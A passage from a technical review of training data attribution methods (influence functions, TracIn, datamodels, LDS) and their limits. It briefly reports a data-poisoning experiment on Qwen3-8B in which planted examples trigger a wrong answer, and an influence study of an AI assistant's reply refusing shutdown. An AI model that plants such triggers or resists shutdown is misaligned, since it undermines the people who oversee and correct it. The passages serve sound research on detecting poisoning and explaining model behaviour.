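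The average Spearman correlation over 487 queries was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). These intervals account only for variation in the choice of queries, so a different set of 50 sequences might give results outside them. But the experimenters chose the sequences at random before calculating any scores, so the agreement is not limited to unusually influential examples.

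We can't tell how much of the gap between a correlation of 0.4 and a perfect correlation is due to noise, because *LoRIF* does not report the noise ratio. If the variance between seeds were 50 times the variance between sequences, the noise-free correlation would be about 0.397 × √2 = 0.56.

In the second experiment, from *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on the Concrete dataset and used unrolled differentiation to predict the effect of removing individual training examples. The correlation between these predictions and the outcomes of single runs was close to 0. When they averaged both the predictions and the outcomes over several hundred seeds, the correlation approached 0.9, even though the runs with and without the example used unrelated seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out is noisy but still valid.

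This conclusion is well supported for unrolled differentiation on a small dataset. It also casts doubt on earlier evidence from Bae and colleagues. They deleted only 20 examples from each model's training set, so their near-zero correlations with cold-start retraining could be largely noise. Influence functions might still have done poorly with more seeds.

### Changes in the spread

An average over seeds can miss an important effect. Suppose that in the worked regression, C's label is 0 instead of 2 and w₃ starts at a random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With C in the data, w₃ ends at 0 in every run. Without C, it stays at its starting value. Removing C therefore leaves the average output unchanged but raises the standard deviation of the output from 0 to 1.

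Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when they trained neural networks to fit a curve through a few points. Removing the point they call x₃₀ shifted the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing x₃₁ shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more across runs.

They propose measuring influence on the whole distribution of outcomes. One option is the change in variance. Another is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes must move, overall, to turn one distribution into the other. To find out whether the choice matters, they retrained on random subsets of the data and ranked the subsets by each measure. This is the share of the top 10% that each ranking had in common with the ranking by change in the mean:

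| Data | Wasserstein distance | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 47% | 8% |
| MNIST | 54% | 11% |

Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so knowing which subsets change the average most is almost no help in predicting which ones change the spread most. Of the methods tested, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance at all well. The ordinary LDS can't detect the other methods' failure because it compares only averages.

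### Influence functions as a limit of training

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a new justification for influence functions, one that doesn't require a convex loss. It starts from unrolled differentiation. Let r be the estimated shift in the parameters from removing example z. Averaged over minibatches, each update changes r by

−ηHr + (η/n) ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The first part is the fading of earlier differences, and the second is the new difference that each use of z creates. If the parameters settle down, r stops changing when the two parts cancel:

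r = (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

This is the influence function's estimate. Their theorem makes the argument precise for stochastic gradient descent that ends at a local minimum, under these assumptions:

- The Hessian and the gradient of z's loss are bounded and change smoothly.
- The learning rate shrinks towards zero at a suitable speed. Its sum over all steps must be infinite, and the sum of its squares finite.
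- The parameters and r stay bounded during training.
- At the minimum, the gradient of z's loss has no component in directions where the training loss is flat.
- Curvatures at the minima are either exactly zero or above some fixed positive value.
- Near the minima, gradient descent with very small steps converges quickly enough.

The loss can have many minima, and the Hessian H may not be invertible. In flat directions, where H⁻¹ does not exist, r keeps a component that depends on the run's history, and the influence function omits this component. On the Concrete dataset, it hardly affected the predictions, and the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training.

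The assumptions still exclude much practical training. A model whose training stops early has not reached the limit, and a constant learning rate breaks the second condition. The theorem also concerns the derivative of training, not the effect of removal. In the original worked regression, unrolled differentiation and the influence function both converge to an effect of zero for C, although the cold-start effect is 2.

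### Influence as a statistical test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could tell training runs that used it from runs that did not. The paper motivates this definition with two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain once should probably remove the first example, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

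A test can make two kinds of error. It can report that the example was missing when it was present, at some rate α, or miss its absence, at some rate β. Lowering one rate raises the other, and the full trade-off is a curve, which is awkward for ranking examples. Panda and colleagues argue that training consists of so many similar steps that the curve approaches the one for two normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The distance μ between their means then describes the whole curve:

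μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, error rates of 5% and 20% give μ = 1.64 + 0.84 = 2.48, and an example that makes no detectable difference has μ = 0. For normal outcomes with equal spread, μ is the average effect divided by the standard deviation across runs, so noise is part of the definition.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs per example. The f-INE algorithm instead uses checkpoints from a single run, plus a second model to reduce the correlation between them. At each checkpoint, it takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the gradient of a random batch, once with the example in the batch and once without. It then measures how well a threshold can separate the two sets of dot products. Their variation comes from batches and checkpoints, and may not match the variation between complete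 runs.

Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data containing 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of them, compared with 44% for LESS, a variant of TracIn that uses cosine similarity. Over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less, relative to their size, between three seeds. But stable scores are not necessarily accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found that cosine similarity scores had an average p-value of 0.003 on MNIST, while the true effects' average p-value was 0.331, and they regard such scores as overconfident. Panda and colleagues did not test whether their scores predict the results of retraining.

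### How much of the gap noise can explain

On the WikiText-2 models, Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC, using five seeds per subset. The attenuation formula shows how differently we should read that number in other settings:

| Task | Seeds per subset | Noise-free value of a measured 0.464 |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 5 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.98 |

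In the first row, the only one that shows a real result, noise in the retrained models accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.54 by which EK-FAC falls short of a perfect score. In the last row, noise would account for nearly all of the shortfall.

The correction multiplies the score, so it barely raises a score that is close to zero. With five seeds on CIFAR-10, a measured LDS of 0.05 would rise only to 0.065. Noise also can't explain a large difference between two methods tested on the same retrained models, because it lowers both scores by about the same factor. On GPT2-small, for example, the dot product scores 0.058 and EK-FAC scores 0.394, which reflects a real difference between the methods.

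When a single example is removed from a large dataset, the noise between seeds can be so large relative to the effect of the removal that a measured correlation near zero is compatible with almost any true correlation. Readers can't interpret the measured correlation unless experimenters report how much the results vary between seeds.

Some disagreements don't come from randomness in training. The logistic regression that Li and colleagues used has the same solution for every seed, so averaging over seeds would not make its one-step and influence-function rankings agree.

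## Removing one example and removing many

Attribution methods usually predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the scores of its members. The sum is right only if each example's effect doesn't depend on what else is in the training set. Duplicates are the simplest case where it does.

### Copies hide each other

We add C′, an identical copy of example C, to the worked regression. Both have the input (0, 0, 1) and the label 2, and w₃ still ends at 2. If we delete C and retrain from zero, C′ still brings w₃ to 2, so the output doesn't change. Deleting only C′ has no effect either. Deleting both leaves w₃ at 0, and the output falls from 2 to 0.

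Exact leave-one-out retraining therefore gives C and C′ a score of zero each, although the model's whole output depends on the pair. Estimating single removals more accurately can't help, because these scores are already exact. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) discusses such cases as masking, where an example belongs to the most influential set of size k but its individual effect is too small to rank in the top k.

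A step-by-step search can also miss the pair. Suppose we remove the example whose deletion lowers the output most, retrain, and repeat. The search removes B first (1.00) and then A (0.22), for a total of 1.22, while removing C and C′ lowers the output by 2.00. The search never restores an example, so once it has removed B, it can't reach the best pair.

Copies that the model doesn't fit perfectly cause a milder version of the problem. A's nine companions are identical to one another, and each holds w₁ down slightly. Here is how much the output rises when we remove k of them:

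| Companions removed | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of exact single effects | True joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.074 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.111 | 0.123 | 0.222 |
| 9 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 2.000 |

In linear regression, the true effect of removing k copies with leverage h each is their summed influence estimate divided by 1 − kh. With h = 0.1 and k = 9, the true effect is ten times the estimate. The correction is largest when few similar examples remain, so it can also change rankings. Removing the nine copies changes the output twice as much as removing B does, but their summed estimate of 0.20 is less than half of B's 0.50.

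Hu and colleagues call it amplification when a group's effect is much larger than the sum of its members' effects. They describe cancellation, in which removing a group has a smaller effect than removing only part of it. They prove that both can make a method that ranks examples by their exact individual effects fail. In one of their examples, the two points with the largest individual effects have large errors, but the most influential pair is two other points with high leverage.

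### Four groups that can replace each other

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give an example with interactions among four groups of training data. A query needs one group from each of two pairs. We can think of groups 1 and 2 as teaching one fact, and groups 3 and 4 as teaching another. With zᵢ = 1 if group i is present and 0 if it is missing, the behaviour is

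v = (z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄)

which is 1 if the model can answer the query and 0 if it can't.

| Groups removed | Behaviour | True effect | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One from each pair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any three, or all four | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No set of additive scores can predict the effect of removing every pair. To predict the two harmful pairs correctly, the scores of groups 1 and 2 must add up to 1, and so must those of groups 3 and 4, so the four scores must total 2. But removing groups 1 and 3 has no effect, and neither does removing groups 2 and 4, so the same four scores must also total 0. Adding corrections for pairs would not be enough either, because multiplying out the formula produces terms with three and four groups.

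Heidari and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small transformers to chain three arithmetic relations, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. In their largest version, 24 removable groups taught two of the three relations each query needed, with three interchangeable groups per relation. They retrained on many subsets and fitted several kinds of predictor to the results. A linear predictor had a normalised squared error of 0.687 after 512 subsets and 0.669 after 1,024. This small improvement suggests that the additive form was the main limit. A predictor that represents interactions compactly had errors of 0.188 and 0.071.

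They had designed that task to contain strong interactions, and the difference was smaller on other tasks. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on made-up associations between sports and music, modelling interactions raised the share of variance predicted from 0.58 to 0.67. On a news classification task, the error in the estimated average effects of the groups fell only from 0.170 to 0.163.

### Linear datamodels that predicted retraining

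Good evidence suggests that effects roughly add up in some real networks. As described earlier, Ilyas and colleagues found in 2022 that linear datamodels predicted the outputs of networks trained on new random halves of CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. They then tested removals that were very different from random halves. For each test image, they removed 10 to 1,280 training images, chosen by rules such as largest datamodel weight, and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in the hard margin had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. On a set of satellite images, the correlation was 0.94.

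These figures pool removals of very different sizes, which makes a high correlation easier to get, since removing 1,280 images usually matters more than removing 10. But the weights also did well when Ilyas and colleagues used them to search for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make the network misclassify a test image. For 20% of the 300 test images, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 training images would be enough, while the best competing method needed more than 600. After retraining without the chosen set, the network misclassified the test image in over 90% of the 300 cases.

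Datamodels get their weights from retrained networks, so their success shows that good additive scores exist for these tasks, but not that those scores can be computed from a trained model's gradients.

### Why averages over random subsets look linear

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, explain the linear fit without a theory of how networks train. Suppose each example enters the training set independently with probability p, and average the output over seeds. The output is then a sum of uncorrelated parts: a constant, one part for each example, one for each pair of examples, and so on. The best linear datamodel captures the constant and the single-example parts, and its mean squared error is the total variance of the remaining parts. Each example's weight equals the average effect of including it in a random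 training set.

To bound the error, draw two random training sets that overlap more than they would by chance, with ρ between 0 and 1 controlling the extra overlap. Let s be the average product of the two outputs, divided by the average squared output. Then

share due to interactions ≤ (1 − s) / (1 − ρ²)

Two large samples of the same data should produce similar models, so s should be close to 1 and interactions should be small. Saunshi and colleagues estimated the share for 1,000 test images, and it was below 0.1 for almost half of them.

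This share is easy to misread because the average squared output includes the constant. In the four-group example with p = ½, interactions make up 19% of the average squared output but 43% of the variation between subsets. The constant part is large when a model is confidently right or wrong about an image, which may partly explain why the linear fit looked best for such images and worst for images near the decision boundary.

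Whether effects add up also depends on the output. Suppose ten related training examples each raise the log-odds of the right answer by 1, starting from −5:

| Examples removed | Log-odds | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.993 |
| One | 4 | 0.982 |
| All ten | −5 | 0.007 |

The ten single effects add up to exactly the joint effect in log-odds, but in probability they add up to 0.11, while removing all ten examples lowers the probability by 0.99. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, for an output that switches sharply once enough related examples are present, a group's effect can exceed the sum of its members' effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size. They suggest that predicting margins instead of probabilities may have helped Ilyas and colleagues get such linear results. They caution that, in principle, a function that looks linear when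 p = 0.5 can behave very differently when p = 0.6, although they don't expect this of most trained networks.

### Adding up influence estimates for groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested local scores by removing groups of training examples and retraining. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each dataset, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. To make the test hard, they chose many groups whose members would push the model in the same direction, such as examples with similar features or gradients.

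The summed influence estimates had Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true effects, but the estimates were usually far too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The wide range of group sizes probably raised the correlations, since a group a hundred times larger tends to have both a larger sum and a larger effect. For naturally occurring groups, each containing the sentences one crowdworker wrote for a language dataset, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86.

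A Newton step predicted most group effects closely, so the estimate's error came mainly from ignoring the curvature that the removed examples had supplied, as with the nine companions. Koh and colleagues could not explain why the rankings were so good. They constructed datasets on which the estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs, and others on which the two were barely correlated even though each group consisted of copies of a single point. The strong correlations must therefore depend on some property of the real datasets, and the experiments do not show whether such correlations would also hold for neural networks.

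### What second-order corrections add

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add some of the missing curvature without computing a new inverse Hessian for every group. Let p now be the fraction of the training set removed, and let c be the group's average curvature in some direction divided by the average over all the data. For a direction that doesn't mix with others, the corrected shift is

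shift ≈ (sum of influence estimates) / (1 − p) × [1 + (c − 1) × p/(1 − p)]

The first factor makes up for the smaller dataset. The bracket accounts for a group that supplied more or less than its share of the curvature. For the nine companions, p = 9/13 and c = 1.3:

| Method | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Sum of influence estimates | 0.20 |
| Divided by 1 − p | 0.65 |
| With the second-order term | 1.09 |
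| True effect | 2.00 |

The correction helps, but it includes only the first terms of a series. The later terms are large when the removed group supplies most of the curvature in some direction.

Basu, You and Feizi found that the second-order term raised the influence estimate's correlation with retraining by more than 55% when they removed half the data in logistic regression on MNIST. The term made little difference for small random groups, but it helped at every size for groups drawn from a single class, because such groups push the parameters in one direction. In a network with two hidden layers, both the first-order and second-order estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with retraining.

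More recent work has had better results with networks. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* expands the query's loss to second order, which adds a term for each pair of examples. The term depends on how closely the two examples' effects align. Suppose the model fits a query exactly and the loss is half the squared error. If two removals each shift the output by 1 in the same direction, either one alone raises the loss by 0.5, but together they raise it by 2. The pairwise estimates tracked the results of retraining without the group substantially better than sums of individual scores did on all six combinations of dataset and model, which included a ResNet-9.

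Neither correction can detect that C and C′ matter together, because both start from the examples' loss gradients, which are zero for this pair.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, avoid loss gradients. They are also concerned with the opposite error, in which a list of top-scoring examples fills up with near-duplicates that add little to one another. Their method scores a whole set by how much the uncertainty about the query grows when the set is missing, using a Gaussian approximation of the network:

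information lost = ½ ln(variance without the set / variance with it)

If an unknown value has a prior variance of 1 and two identical observations, each with a noise variance of 0.01, the score is 0.34 for removing one observation and 2.65 for removing both. The score therefore accounts for the redundancy between the two copies. It uses gradients of the model's output, which can be nonzero even for a perfectly fitted example. But it ignores labels, so it can't show whether an example helps or harms the query.

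### What the LDS can reveal about interactions

The LDS tests predictions made by adding up fixed scores, so it tests the scores and the assumption of additivity together. A low LDS may mean that the scores are poor or that no additive scores would do well. With enough retrained subsets, an experimenter can distinguish these explanations by fitting a linear datamodel. If the fitted weights also give poor predictions for new subsets after a correction for noise, interactions between examples are probably the cause.

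LDS can be high even when interactions are large. If the four groups are mixed with many irrelevant ones and the subsets are random halves of the data, equal positive scores for the four groups and zero for the rest give an LDS of 0.78 without noise. These scores predict that removing groups 1 and 2 has the same effect as removing groups 1 and 3, but removing 1 and 2 destroys the behaviour, while removing 1 and 3 has no effect. The exact leave-one-out scores are all zero, so they can't rank the subsets.

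An LDS test with random halves measures each example's effect when about half of the other data is missing, whereas leave-one-out measures it when everything else is present. Heidari and colleagues show that both are points on a single curve. If every other group is present with probability t, the average effect of adding group 1 is t(1 − t)(2 − t). For one of ten copies of an essential example, it is (1 − t)⁹:

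| Chance that each other group or copy is present | Average effect of group 1 | Average effect of one of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.171 | 0.387 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.099 | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose another group has no substitutes and always raises the output by 0.2. With half the data present, group 1 has the larger average effect, 0.375 compared with 0.2. With all the data present, removing group 1 doesn't change the output, while removing the other group still lowers it by 0.2. Scores that perfectly describe random halves of the data would therefore rank these two groups in the wrong order for someone who plans to delete only one of them.

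Ilyas and colleagues saw a similar dependence on subset size in real images. For one CIFAR-10 test image, datamodels fitted using random 10% subsets of the training data gave their largest weights to a set of near-duplicates, which datamodels fitted using random 50% subsets missed. For some other images, the datamodels fitted using the larger subsets found closer matches. Their explanation is that removing one image hardly changes the output when many similar images remain, whereas an unusual image may depend on a few training images whose effect is easier to isolate in larger subsets.

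Random subsets also rarely exclude every copy of a duplicated example. A random half of the data lacks all ten copies of an example about once in 1,024 draws, so a test with 100 halves has only about a 9% chance of including at least one such half. Removing 1% of the data at a time, as Ilyas and Engstrom did for MAGIC, comes closer to leave-one-out, but removes both copies of an example that appears twice in only about one subset in 10,000. To find out whether a model depends on a duplicated document, an experimenter has to remove all of its copies at once and retrain.

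## What an attribution score can be taken to mean

Wei and colleagues distinguish between sensitivity, which is how much a finished model would change if training continued with or without a training example, and contribution, which is how much the example changed the model during the training that produced it. Like warm-start and cold-start retraining, the two agree when the training loss has a single lowest point, but they can differ greatly in neural networks.

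In the worked regression, the model has no sensitivity to C because it already fits C perfectly, but C contributed all of the query's output. A new example D, with the same input and label as A but never used for training, contributed nothing. One gradient step on D would still raise the output by 0.10, so D has the same one-step score as A. A local score can be computed for any example, whether or not the model trained on it, so a high score is not evidence that the model learned from that example.

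What people can measure also depends on what they have besides the training data:

| Access | Possible measurement | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Retraining on different subsets | The training procedure |
| Saved checkpoints | Tracing an example's effect through the run | That particular run |
| Finished model only | Further training, or gradients of the final model | The finished model |

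The last row applies to most people who download a model. Wei and colleagues argue that these users cannot "go back in time" to measure contributions and should ask about sensitivity instead. This is sensible advice, but sensitivity is not a substitute for contribution.

### Three views of the right reference

One view is that retraining is the only true reference. To say that a model gives an answer because of a certain document is to say that a model trained without the document would behave differently, and only a run without it can test that. But retraining has no single result, because the outcome depends on the starting point, the seed and what else is in the data.

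Bae and colleagues, and later Wei and colleagues, treat local measurements as legitimate targets in their own right. People use the finished model, and any later fine-tuning starts from it, so it is useful to know how it would respond to an example. However, users often read local scores as statements about where a behaviour came from, and Example D shows why the scores can't be read that way.

As described at the start, Li and colleagues argue that no score has a definite meaning until someone states the behaviour, the change to the data and the training process. Even that is not enough, because almost any score is the exact answer to some question. Li and colleagues show this for similarity scores, which compare a query and a training example by the dot product of their features φ. Suppose the features are fixed, the model's output is w · φ(x), and we take one step of size η that raises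 the output on training example xₖ, whatever its label. The weights change by ηφ(xₖ), so the output on the query q changes by

η φ(q) · φ(xₖ)

The similarity score is therefore the exact effect of a training step that no one would normally take. A user has to show that this effect is what they want to measure, which depends on how they plan to use the scores.

### Finding mislabelled data

A user looking for mislabeled examples needs only a ranking that puts them near the top. The scores don't have to predict the result of retraining, because a person can check each flagged example.

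Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to about 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18 on them. They then ranked the images by how much each one appeared to harm the model on 5,000 other images with verified labels. To judge the rankings they used the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that really have wrong labels, and recall is the share of all the wrong labels found so far. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random one has an area of about 0.2 here. They measured harm to the verified images in three ways:

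| Method | Loss | Logit of the right class | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step score | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

Replacing the loss with the logit raised TracIn's result from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered the influence function's from 0.535 to 0.421. No behaviour was best for every method. A comparison that used only the loss would therefore have ranked TracIn last, even though it can outperform both of the other methods.

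The best choice also depends on how many images someone is willing to check. With the logit, 99.5% of the images in the top 1% of the one-step ranking had wrong labels, but the area under its curve was only 0.345. That ranking would suit someone who plans to check 450 images, but not someone who wants to find most of the errors.

Li and colleagues also removed the top 10% of each ranking and retrained. With TracIn, test accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points when the ranking used the logit and by 1.06 points when it used the loss. With the influence function and the hard margin, it rose by 2.21 points, while removing random images lowered it. About 83% of the images removed by TracIn with the logit were mislabelled, so accuracy rose even though roughly 760 correctly labelled images were lost, which a person checking the flagged images could have kept.

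### Choosing data for the next updates

Someone choosing what to train on next needs to know how an example would change the current model over the coming updates, so a local effect is the right target.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng and colleagues tested how far ahead such a score should measure an example's effect. At each update, their program draws a batch of candidates at random, estimates how much training on each one would lower the validation loss K updates later, and trains on the best. With K = 0, the score measures only the immediate effect. They compared this with offline selection, which completes a full training run, scores every example by its effect on the final model, and then trains a new model on the selected data.

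The experiments used two small networks trained on MNIST, and Llama 3.2-1B fine-tuned on two sets of instructions. In all four settings, a short look-ahead matched or beat offline selection. The look-ahead length, K, was 10 for the fully connected network, 5 for the convolutional network and 2 for Llama. Scores that accounted for the AdamW optimiser also selected better data than scores that assumed plain gradient descent.

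Deng and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off. A longer look-ahead includes more of an example's later effects but accumulates more error from the straight-line approximation. The comparison with offline selection doesn't test this explanation cleanly, because offline scores also come from an earlier run and have to carry over to a new model trained on different data. Their experiment on the fully connected network is a better test because they varied K directly. Of the four values they tried, the best was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. This fits the explanation, since smaller steps add less error, although 25 was the largest value tested and an even longer look-ahead might have done better at the lowest rate.

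Offline selection can match or beat a short look-ahead when the learning rate is low, the run is short, or the model is in a late stage of fine-tuning.

### Predicting the effect of deleting data

To predict the effect of deleting a set of training data, a user needs a reference model retrained with the whole set removed at once, from the starting point they will use. That starting point is random parameters for a pretraining corpus and the pretrained model for fine-tuning data. Retraining from the pretrained model takes much less compute and usually involves less noise.

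The best results come from fine-tuning. In the Qwen3-8B experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues poisoned 500 of 5,000 training examples, and the fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of the prompts meant to trigger it. When they removed the 10% of examples ranked highest by TracIn, computed on the answer's logit, and fine-tuned again, the rate fell to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary questions. About 84% of the removed examples were poisoned, so around 80 poisoned examples remained, too few to teach the behaviour.

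Access to checkpoints made the poisoned examples much easier to find. With the same logit, TracIn's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.872, while the one-step score's was 0.221. The finished model had probably learned the poisoned examples so well that their gradients were small.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a broader behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on datasets in which half the examples contained, for instance, bad medical advice or insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They measured the model's internal activity along a direction associated with a trait such as "evil", instead of a query's loss. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially lowered the trait, as rated by another language model. Their method did best on all four datasets.

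A much simpler score was comparable to ordinary influence functions in many settings and about 20 times faster. It is the dot product of the trait's direction with the model's internal activity on each training example, so it uses no gradients and doesn't estimate the effect of a training step. So when removing the top-ranked data has the intended effect, we know that the ranking found useful examples, but we don't know that any example's score equals the effect of removing it.

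Removal does not always work so well. Luo and colleagues found that deleting high-influence examples had erratic effects on whether models declined unanswerable questions. The difference may arise because the poisoned examples were the only source of the planted answer, whereas a model can learn to decline questions from many other examples and from pretraining. Confirming that a deletion worked requires retraining the model and measuring the behaviour.

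### Explaining a language model's output

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was an AI assistant's reply refusing to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 highest-scoring training sequences shared short phrases with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the highest-scoring sequence was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal seems lonely and asks its crew to stay.

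According to Anthropic's research summary, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, near-identical passages at the top of the ranking would suggest that the model stitches together pieces of its training data, while passages related only by theme suggest that it has learned more abstract concepts. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating characters and descriptions from its training data. They consider the ranking only weak evidence against the alternative, that the model was planning, because a planning ability learned from very many sequences might not put any one of them near the top.

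Grosse and colleagues computed the influences on pretrained models, although a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply. Each score therefore estimates how one more copy of a sequence would change a pretrained model's probability of producing the reply, which is a narrower claim than that the sequence caused it. They searched only part of the training data, included only some of the model's layers, and checked their estimates against the PBRF instead of retraining. They also warn that the scores are local to the final weights and could miss important changes during training, such as the formation of new circuits.

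Grosse and colleagues measured the influence of training sequences on a query that asked the model to translate English into Mandarin. A sequence with each English sentence before its translation had an influence of 0.116. Putting the Mandarin first reduced it to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. These scores suggest that the finished model would learn little about this task from another passage with the Mandarin first. Grosse and colleagues stress that this result concerns influence functions and not the whole of training, during which a model might still learn to generalise from one order to the other.

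#### Testing the rankings by withholding data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution rankings with the pairs of models described earlier, one trained with the sentences that have a chosen property and one trained without them. They identified those sentences with grammatical filters or by the names in a fact. For each query that only the full model got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

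They studied four grammatical constructions and a set of facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. Each query paired a correct sentence with at least one incorrect one, and they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influences on the two. These are the highest shares they found among the top ten for the largest grammar model and the two fact models:

| Property | Share of the top ten |
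|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on Common Corpus | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC gave the best results on grammar and TrackStar on facts. One-step scores were consistently the weakest. Keyword search with BM25 found relevant sentences for reflexive pronouns 100% of the time and matched the best attribution method for question word order, but did worse on everything else.

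Many of the other retrieved sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In practice, a user often has only the model's output and no incorrect version to compare it with. Without that comparison, the rankings were similar for "there" sentences, question word order and facts, but much less useful for reflexives and words such as "anymore".

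The evidence is stronger for grammar than for facts. Removing the relevant sentences lowered the largest model's accuracy on words such as "anymore" from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the facts that Wikipedia covered well enough to learn, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, a net loss of about 103 facts out of 3,221. Since 261 facts went from right to wrong, about 158 must have gone from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing data about one fact can help with another, because deleting mentions of Warsaw makes a model less likely to name it as the Czech capital. Some of the changes in both directions could also be noise, because they trained only one pair of models and used a different data order for each.

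The low recovery rates for facts also come partly from a strict definition, which counted a sentence as correct only if it named both halves of the fact. For the Wikipedia model, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named both halves and 66% named only one. But for less common names, the experimenters had also removed the sentences that named only one half, so some of the sentences they counted as misses were among the data whose removal had changed the answer.

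#### Confident predictions and repeated facts

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this ambiguity by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, each about a function that always returns the same value. Only the documents about those facts could have taught the model the answers. TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC's recovery fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents written in the same style as the queries reduced TRAK's recovery to almost nothing.

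They traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives the right token (a word or part of a word) a probability of p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −ln(p / (1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the other one. The tokens that state a fact are often the ones that the model has learned best, so they can almost disappear from the score, just as C does in the worked regression. Irrelevant tokens then dominate the document's average.

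Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with the negative log-odds and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one of the hardest settings, this raised the recovery rate of a simple gradient dot product from 1% to 100%. On an existing benchmark of real facts, changing only the loss improved retraining test results for all three methods they tried, by up to 4.9 times.

These changes help a user find the documents that support an answer, which is a different task from predicting the effect of deleting one of them. If 50 documents teach the same fact, accurate leave-one-out scores would probably be close to zero for all of them, as they are for exact copies, so the scores would do badly on this test.

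### Assigning credit or payment

Payment for past training data depends on how much the data contributed, so local scores are a poor basis for it. A scheme based on the final model's gradients would pay nothing for C. The natural comparison is with models retrained without any of one owner's data, averaged over seeds so that the payment doesn't depend on chance.

Even exact retraining results don't determine how to divide the money. Suppose C and its copy C′ belong to different people. Under leave-one-out, neither person would be paid, although together the two examples raise the query's output by 2. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, handles this case better. It adds the examples one at a time in every possible order and credits each with the average change in output when it is added. Whichever of C and C′ is added first raises the output by 2 and the other adds nothing, so each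 is credited with 1.

However, the owner of C′ could now upload two more copies. Each of the four identical examples would earn 0.5, so this owner's total would rise to 1.5 and the other owner's would fall to 0.5. Whether to pay for copies is a question of fairness, and a more accurate attribution method would not resolve it.

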